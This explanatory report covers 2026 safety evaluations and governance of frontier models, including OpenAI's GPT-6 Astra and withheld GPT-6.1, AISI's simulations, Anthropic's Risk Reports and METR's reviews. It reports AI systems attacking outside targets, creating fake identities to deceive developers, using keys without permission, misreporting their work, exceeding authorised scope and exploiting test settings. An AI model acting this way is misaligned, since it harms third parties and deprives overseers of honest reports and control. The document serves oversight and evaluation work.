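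This hardly matters for cybersecurity, because Astra had already shown the dangerous ability. It matters more in biology, where OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical because it scored below the limit on four tests. Three of the four were new, and OpenAI set their limits provisionally, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It was retiring two older tests, one partly because early versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperforms unless told to, but the Critical rating in cybersecurity is better supported than the lower rating in biology.

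OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed the decline in monitorability. The company released Astra because its tests suggested that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules in the first place. It said it would not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, without new ways to show that models behave well outside their training.

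### Changes to the system card

OpenAI changed the published card on three dates in September:

- On 9 September it explained how its alignment tests related to Astra's training. It also added that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded.
- On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong settings. It also added two smaller GPT-6 models and reran several alignment tests in slightly updated versions.
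- On 29 September it added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

None of these entries changed the Critical rating, the safeguards or the terms of access, but the changes of 9 September narrowed the claim about alignment. The launch summary called Astra better aligned without mentioning the limits of the tests, while the revised summary in the card refers readers to those limits.

The rerun tests gave similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted bait in 59.6% of cases, up from 55.4%, and Astra still never did.

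The addition of dots let the model work continuously as an agent. This gives it more chances to act without supervision, so test results from short sessions may not apply to continuous use.

### AISI's study of attacks outside the permitted scope

On 28 September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders when its only task was to complete a security test, as other models had done in recent incidents.

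AISI gave the models difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

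OpenAI had reported in the system card that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The article's title describes the rarer case. A clear instruction cut the rate about thirtyfold, but users often won't write one because they don't expect a model to attack outside targets.

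The 29.2% and 12% figures probably differ because they come from different scenarios or ways of counting. The difference does not show that the model got worse after release, because AISI tested Astra beforehand. Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket wrote about the first results the day after the launch, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI thus released the model knowing about the behaviour and relied on its safeguards to block it.

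The September study added a comparison with older models, which points the opposite way from OpenAI's bait test. Both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and the chance to attack something it shouldn't. Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test and far worse in the September study. Part of the difference may be ability, since completing a supply-chain attack takes skill. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and decided that its actions were harmless. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results, but still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

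### Critics and defenders of the release

Critics on LessWrong mostly doubt the alignment claim. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* finds no convincing evidence that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the published tests. It questions the bait test in particular, because Astra may have known it was being evaluated. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts most of OpenAI's main claims, including the Critical rating. But it considers some conclusions unjustified, such as the claim that Astra can't hide its reasoning in ordinary text, and suggests that some of the improved behaviour could be a warning sign.

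OpenAI argued for the release on four grounds. It built several of the tests, including the one with the automatic reviewer, after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model showed signs of knowing about the test. Models reasoned about grading and monitoring at almost the same rate in the simulation as in real use, which suggests that the simulation was realistic. Finally, testers had switched off safeguards that protect the public version.

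OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in everyday coding and office work. It doesn't support that claim for hard hacking tasks, where the results conflict. The release decision therefore depended more on the classifiers, the monitor and the access limits than OpenAI's emphasis on alignment suggests.

### Withholding GPT-6.1

Also on 28 September, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

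Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users. The press accounts give no test scores, so they don't show how far short it fell. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain also told CNBC that the company wants internal development to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The announcement was about release, so OpenAI may still have been using the model internally.

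GPT-6 Astra had some of the same faults. It bypassed 19% of the warnings in one test, used a secret key without permission in another, and attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims about data it had falsified. A rule against releasing a model that showed any such behaviour would have blocked both releases.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor. GPT-6 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the company's own tests, while GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 on honesty. Such a rule prevents a decline from one release to the next, but the outcome depends on which tests are used, and GPT-6 would have failed the comparison on AISI's tests.

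The decline in monitorability is a second reason to be stricter with GPT-6.1. If a monitor can learn less from a model's reasoning, the developer depends more on the model to report its actions honestly, which GPT-6.1 did less well.

Users also lost little when OpenAI withheld the model, since they already had GPT-6 Astra. In the earlier calculation, a small loss from delay justifies waiting even when the chance of harm is small. OpenAI still gave up a product it had meant to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and did so publicly just before a conference where it usually presents new products. This is some evidence that its safety review can stop a release.

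### GPT-6.2 and the December test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1. To answer the objection that stopped GPT-6.1, OpenAI would need to show that the new model stays within scope and reports its work at least as honestly as GPT-6 Astra on the same tests. The new model's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's comparison is mildly reassuring. But exploiting a badly built test is only one way to go beyond a task, and the rate is weak evidence of whether a model describes its work truthfully.

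Two weeks after the release, AISI published new evidence on the models' hacking ability in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the network's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that its true success rate in this setting is above about 78%.

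The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The setting was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and one of the Windows protections did not work in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, although the centre advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

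The December result came three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. In September, Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. If OpenAI had relied on that finding to rate the model High, it would have had to reopen the assessment in December and strengthen the safeguards on a model already in wide use. It had instead rated the model Critical, so the new result only confirmed the existing rating.

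The December test does not measure whether GPT-6.2 stays within its instructions, because AISI told the models to attack the network. The most useful comparison on that question would be between GPT-6.2's rate in the supply-chain simulation and the rates for GPT-6 Astra (29.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (6.3%).

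## Keeping the assessment current after release

A developer may sell a model for a year or more after releasing it. In that time, users find new jailbreaks, the developer changes the safeguards, and researchers discover things that were unknown at launch. To keep the assessment accurate, the developer has to monitor use and incidents, reassess the model on fixed dates and after certain events, and log what changed. It also needs a way to restrict or withdraw the model if it finds a serious enough problem.

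### Monitoring, logging and withdrawal

Monitoring starts with what users are doing, and in October 2024 Anthropic described the layers of monitoring it planned. Classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time. Afterwards, a small, cheap model would scan the conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When staff found a new jailbreak, they would patch the safeguards. If the patch took time, they would adjust the model's prompting in the meantime and refer difficult cases to human reviewers.

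Developers also have to search old records, because some incidents go unnoticed when they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access. The search found the three cases of unauthorised access by Claude that the company disclosed in July, but it missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in that set. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February without knowing about the incident.

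The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is fairly reassuring, although a model from the same family reviewed them.

Reassessment triggers work only if someone monitors for the events that set them off, and they work best when they specify a number. For example, a developer might decide to repeat its hacking tests once more than 10% of customers have connected the model to a command line. If the share is 2% at launch, a weekly count is enough to show when it passes 10%.

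A change log should give the date of each change, the version affected, the claims in the assessment that depend on what changed, and the person who decided whether those claims still hold. It should also keep the old text. METR (2026) did this with its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, then updated the review after Anthropic planned changes to the report. It published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what it thought at each point.

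The developer should also decide in advance what each kind of bad finding leads to. This table shows one way to do it.

| Finding | First step | Time limit | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak with limited effects | Patch the classifier | Days | Safeguards team |
| A jailbreak that gives access to help with weapons | Block the whole topic until a patch works | Hours | Person on call |
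| A new test suggests that the model has crossed a capability threshold | Add the safeguards for that threshold, or limit access to vetted users | One week | Safety officer |
| The model has caused serious harm that the developer can't explain | Suspend the model or the feature involved | Hours | Person on call |

The developer has to build these options before it needs them, as OpenAI had when it rolled back GPT-4o.

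### Anthropic's reporting cycle

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on its *coverage date*, which is no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that the company has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

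Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to remain applicable for several months, which is hard if staff have to rewrite them for every late change.

A report must describe the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it. It must also describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed from what the previous report described. If Anthropic began using a risky new model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This requirement is useful because it makes the company compare its earlier judgements with what happened next.

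Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could be significantly riskier than any of those, which starts the 30-day deadline described earlier.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026, according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk ratings in two of four areas, misalignment and help with known chemical and biological weapons, though neither went above "low". In the weapons area, it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the company was less sure of it because its best task-based tests had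 saturated.

Anthropic can also change the cycle. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and considered the periodic reports among the few parts likely to matter. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

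### What can change between two reports

The dates of the August report show how old an assessment can get within the rules.

| Date | Event | Days since the coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Coverage date | 0 |
| 24 July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | 9 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | 30 |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the fourth hacking incident | 56 |
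| 20 October | METR reviews the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |
| 14 February 2027 | Last date for the next Risk Report | 214 |

If Anthropic takes all the time it is allowed, its latest full assessment will describe the company as it was seven months earlier. The August report was already out of date when it was published, because Opus 5 came out after the coverage date. System cards are supposed to fill this gap, but they rely on the Risk Report, so an error in the report carries over into them.

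A weakness of the rule on significantly more capable models is that a series of modest improvements might never require an analysis. An analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so each card raises the level that the next model has to exceed.

The rule also doesn't cover a safeguard that fails while the model stays the same. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest report, or to track noteworthy deviations and disclose them, generally in the next report. If staff found a broken classifier a week after a report came out, the public might not hear about it for almost six months. The EU Code could require an earlier update, but that update would go to the AI Office.

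Scheduled reports can miss faults like the classifier gap. Anthropic first put these classifiers on a model in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap would still have been open when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026. A report doesn't reveal a fault if its writers assume the safeguards are working as designed. A developer could catch many such faults within a day by sending a fixed set of forbidden test requests through every product and access route, and alerting staff whenever one gets an answer.

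### METR's review of the misalignment section

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of the part of the August report that deals with models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for outside evaluators in October, because it had hired them before the announcement.

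The section builds its case from a series of claims, which the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists. The main ones are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic hasn't found, is very unlikely.
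- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that remain.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

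How long METR's agreement lasts depends on the reason for it. Good monitoring or successful alignment training might also protect against a somewhat more capable model, but an argument from limited ability weakens with every new model. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities may change suddenly with scale. The agreement therefore applies to the models of 15 July. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had released several newer ones, including Opus 5.5.

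Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a mild review reflected METR's opinion or Anthropic's edits.

### METR's review of the automated research section

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was much more thorough. It covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research so much that other risks arrive before anyone is ready. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

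Under its policy, Anthropic looks for "dramatic acceleration", which roughly means that AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though with significant uncertainty.

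The interval includes 2, so the benchmark estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the evidence showed that it had. A few days later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that it had not. Mowshowitz objected that the company couldn't be confident of this after METR's findings, but he accepted Anthropic's judgement that misalignment risk was still low.

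The answer also affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic must accept. Its policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic then asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. The trust that oversees the company can also request a review. But a developer that is slow to recognise that a model has crossed the threshold also delays the compulsory review of that judgement.

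METR submitted an account of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

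METR's researchers changed their minds several times about what might slow further progress as they received more detailed information, and said they were still not confident in their assessment. A reviewer who had stopped after the first batch of documents might have published a different conclusion.

### Audits that lapse when something changes

METR's reviews followed Anthropic's timetable, but outsiders can also examine a whole company at regular intervals. METR piloted this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR (2026) later argued for periodic assessments of companies over checks of a single model at release. Periodic assessments can cover models that the public never sees, and they don't have to be finished before a launch.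 They still go out of date, and one that covers four weeks in February and March provides little evidence about a model that a company starts using in April.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors examine slow-changing matters periodically and fast-changing ones continuously. A company's governance, for instance, may stay the same for a year, while its models and classifiers can change in a week. A certificate would lapse after any material change, even if its expiry date was months away.

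A certificate that lapses when the system changes materially would fix the main weakness of a dated report. A seven-month-old report looks the same whether or not the company has since replaced its safeguards, but customers and regulators can see from a lapsed certificate that the evidence no longer matches the system. This works only if somebody reports the change, and the company is usually the first to know. Someone also has to decide which changes are material. If the company decides, it has the same freedom as under California's law, and an auditor would need constant access to the company's systems to decide instead.

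Frequent releases are another difficulty. Anthropic released at least six models in the 26 weeks from June to November 2026. If each release had cancelled the company's certificate and each new audit had taken four weeks, with no overlap between audits, Anthropic would have had no valid certificate for 24 of those weeks. Customers would soon learn to ignore the lapses. A better system would certify each part separately, so that a new classifier cancelled only the classifiers' certificate. Srivastava's register of evidence works in a similar way.

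If nothing happens when a certificate lapses, the company has little reason to renew it. If the company has to stop selling the model, it has a reason to dispute any decision that a change was material. A workable compromise might be a fixed grace period in which the company can keep selling the model with tighter limits on access.

Audits of this kind also take a lot of skilled people's time. METR's study of Anthropic took months and about 15 interviews, and Anthropic assigned two of its most knowledgeable researchers to help with data and analysis. Continuous auditing at several companies would need many more skilled auditors and company staff, and testers already complain of too little time and access. Auditors with permanent access to sensitive systems would also become targets for spies and thieves.

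### Clearing changes to medical devices in advance

US medical device regulators let manufacturers settle part of this problem before release. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. FDA guidance on devices that use AI divides the plan into three parts:

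- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the software on scans from more hospitals.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the results that an update must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, one by one and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

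Changes made under the plan have to keep the device's intended use, so a manufacturer can't use the plan to turn software that detects collapsed lungs into software that detects cancer. The FDA also expects the changes to be specific enough to test, which rules out a general permission to improve the product. Under the usual rules, a change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The same rules apply if the manufacturer wants to use a test that the protocol doesn't allow.

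When a manufacturer uses a device with a plan as its predicate in a 510(k) submission, the law also requires it to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of permitted updates from lowering the standard for the next device.

### One update under a plan

In an invented example, the FDA has cleared software that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from additional hospitals. Under the protocol, every update has to pass a test on 2,000 new scans, 400 of them showing a collapsed lung, from hospitals that contributed no training data. For the two overall scores, the result that counts is the lower end of the likely range,

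p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of scans that the software gets right and n is the number of scans. The manufacturer runs the cleared version and the retrained one on the same scans.

| Check | Requirement in the plan | Retrained version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs detected | Lower end at least 85% | 364 of 400 (91%), lower end 88.6% | Pass |
| Healthy lungs correctly cleared | Lower end at least 87% | 1,440 of 1,600 (90%), lower end 88.8% | Pass |
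| Collapsed lungs detected on scans from portable machines | No more than 5 points below the cleared version | 48 of 60 (80%), against 53 of 60 (88%) for the cleared version | Fail |

The cleared version detected 352 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 88%, so the update is better overall. But the update is worse on portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Nor can it release the update for fixed machines alone, because the plan doesn't mention that option. The manufacturer can add more portable scans to the training data and test the next version on fresh scans while hospitals keep using the cleared version.

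With only 60 portable scans, the difference of five could be partly due to chance, and the rule will sometimes block a good update. The advantage is that the manufacturer agreed to the rule before it had a result to defend. If the update had passed, the manufacturer could have installed it without asking the FDA again, after recording the results and revising the labelling where necessary.

If hospitals then ask for a version that works on children, the manufacturer has to submit a new application, because the FDA cleared the device for adults and the plan covers only more scans of the same kind.

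### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

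Under this rule, the manufacturer of the X-ray software could retrain it without a new assessment if the planned retraining and its limits had been documented from the start. Extending the software to children would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as a hospital that retrains the software for its own purposes, takes over the provider's duties.

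The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. This spares manufacturers much work on old products, but gives them a reason to avoid updating an old version even when an update would make it safer.

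Both rules depend on knowing in advance what will change, which is much easier for software with one purpose than for a frontier model. The developer of a frontier model could still write a plan for changes it closely controls. A plan for replacing a classifier might require the new version to block every known jailbreak the old one blocked and to withstand a fixed number of hours of new attacks. A plan for raising a computing limit might require the developer to repeat the hacking tests at the new limit and the model to stay below an agreed score. This approach suits further training less well, because a developer can't list abilities it doesn't expect.

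## Changing the thresholds themselves

A retraining plan for X-ray software works because the required scores stay fixed while the software changes. With frontier models, the thresholds can also go out of date. The developer then has to rewrite the standard it uses to judge its own products, and outsiders will want to know whether it did so because the old standard was wrong or only because it was inconvenient.

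To find out whether the test or the threshold is at fault, the developer can imagine that it knows exactly what the model can do. It needs a better test if the threshold would then settle the decision, and a better threshold if not.

A threshold might cover models that "significantly help" a beginner to make a known weapon. If a model answers every question on a virology quiz, a laboratory trial could show whether it also helps beginners in practice. But if 12% of beginners in the trial succeed with the model and 8% without it, no further test can establish whether the four-percentage-point difference is "significant", because the threshold doesn't specify a number.

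A clear threshold can also require the wrong thing, such as safeguards at release when the harm happens during testing. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026.

### OpenAI's framework since 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second rating determined what it could do with the model.

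OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for risks that the company would prepare for in advance. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do without such models), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas met the criteria. Five others became "research categories", for which OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests.

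| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Announced since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No new list |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Still High and Critical |
| Release | Only if the rating after safeguards is medium or lower | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Also a safety review before each new stage |
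| Further development | Only if the rating after safeguards is high or lower | A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI calls for thresholds shared by all developers |

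The most disputed change in 2025 was the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, saying it would handle persuasion through its model behavior rules, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unpersuasive and put it to OpenAI's o3 model, which generated a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

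In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the EU Code and California's law. The document covers "harmful manipulation", a risk that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. European rules led the company to cover the risk again, but without the old threshold.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 text clearly better than the 2023 version (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*), partly because it covered the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, and he concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. This criticism holds up, since "sufficiently minimize" has the same weakness as "significantly help".

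### Why the 2025 limits stopped fitting

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The company wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one.

The Hugging Face break-in shows where the old limits failed, because it happened at a stage and risk level for which they required little. Under the 2025 rules, a High model needed safeguards before release, and only a Critical model also needed them during development. The agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI later gave that rating first to Astra, which was not involved. The break-in also resembled two of the research categories, "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards", more closely than the powerful hacking tool that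 the cybersecurity threshold mainly described.

The test was also part of the problem. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its capabilities. With a better evaluation, OpenAI might have monitored the model under the old rules.

OpenAI has published parts of a new version of the framework but does not appear to have published a full one by early December. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that a framework to codify these practices was still in preparation. OpenAI's post of 18 November, which set out the three stages from research to release, added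 that models should train without live internet access. The old ratings remain in use, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November.

OpenAI tightened its practice before it changed its written limits. That is much better than the reverse, but it leaves outsiders unsure which text applies. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient, but in November 2026 it wrote that decisions "may be reviewed" with that group. This could be loose drafting or a real change, and outsiders can't tell which without a revised framework. Guidelines are also harder to enforce, because California can penalise a company for breaking its published safety framework but probably not for falling short of a blog post.

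### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic has gone further and changed what its thresholds are for. Its first policy, in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments that required Anthropic to apply a fixed set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a certain level of ability. The company described Levels 2 and 3 in detail and deliberately left Level 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them later.

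Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this ladder with two lists. The first contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do. The second matches levels of ability with the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need. The company's Risk Reports must address the gaps between its own measures and the second list. A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

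Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- It often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold.
- Governments, especially in Washington, had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels.

The first reason mostly concerns the limits of the tests, and it doesn't justify dropping a commitment. When tests were inconclusive, the old policy already required the stronger safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic found the burden reasonable. But the uncertainty did undermine Anthropic's hope of using its thresholds to persuade others to act.

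The third reason does concern the limits. If no company can stop the most capable state hackers, as RAND found, a promise to do so before continuing is in effect a promise not to continue. Anthropic considered defining Levels 4 and 5 to be easy to satisfy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That seems right, since a limit that only looks strict is worse than none. But RAND's finding was only about the security of model weights, and Anthropic loosened its commitments in all areas.

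Revisions have since become frequent. The first version of the policy lasted 13 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed version 3.0 after five weeks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, 134 days after version 3.0. According to the contents page of the August Risk Report, Anthropic had by then updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A few months later, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the AI research threshold. Determining whether the new wording is looser requires seeing the same models scored under both versions.

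### Revising a threshold in the open

A developer could make that comparison routine by following the same steps each time:

1. Name a decision that the old threshold would get wrong, and explain why.
2. Score existing models under the old and new thresholds.
3. Publish both texts and both sets of scores.
4. Have people with no responsibility for the product approve the change.
5. Loosen a threshold only between release decisions.

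In an invented example, a developer wants to replace its old threshold, a score of 80% on a virology quiz, with one based on a laboratory trial. A model would cross the new threshold if it raised beginners' success rate in the trial by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Quiz score | Gain in the trial | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on sale since 2024 | 58% | 1 point | Below | Below |
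| B, on sale since 2025 | 83% | 4 points | Over | Below |
| C, on sale since early 2026 | 91% | 12 points | Over | Over |
| D, due for release next month | 94% | 9 points | Over | Below |

The developer has a good reason for the change, because a trial is closer to the real danger than a quiz. But the new threshold would exempt model D from the stronger safeguards by a single point, a month before its launch. If the developer had chosen 8 points instead of 10, model D would still be over the threshold. Outsiders have far more reason to trust the threshold if the developer set it before seeing model D's result.

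The trial's margin of error matters as well. Suppose each group had 100 beginners, of whom 8% succeeded without model D and 17% with it. The true gain could then be as high as

9 + 1.645 × √(8 × 92 / 100 + 17 × 83 / 100) ≈ 17 points

so the trial hasn't shown that model D is below the new threshold either. The developer should keep the stronger safeguards on it. For model B, a trial of the same size gives an upper end of about 11 points, so the developer would need a larger trial before relaxing anything.

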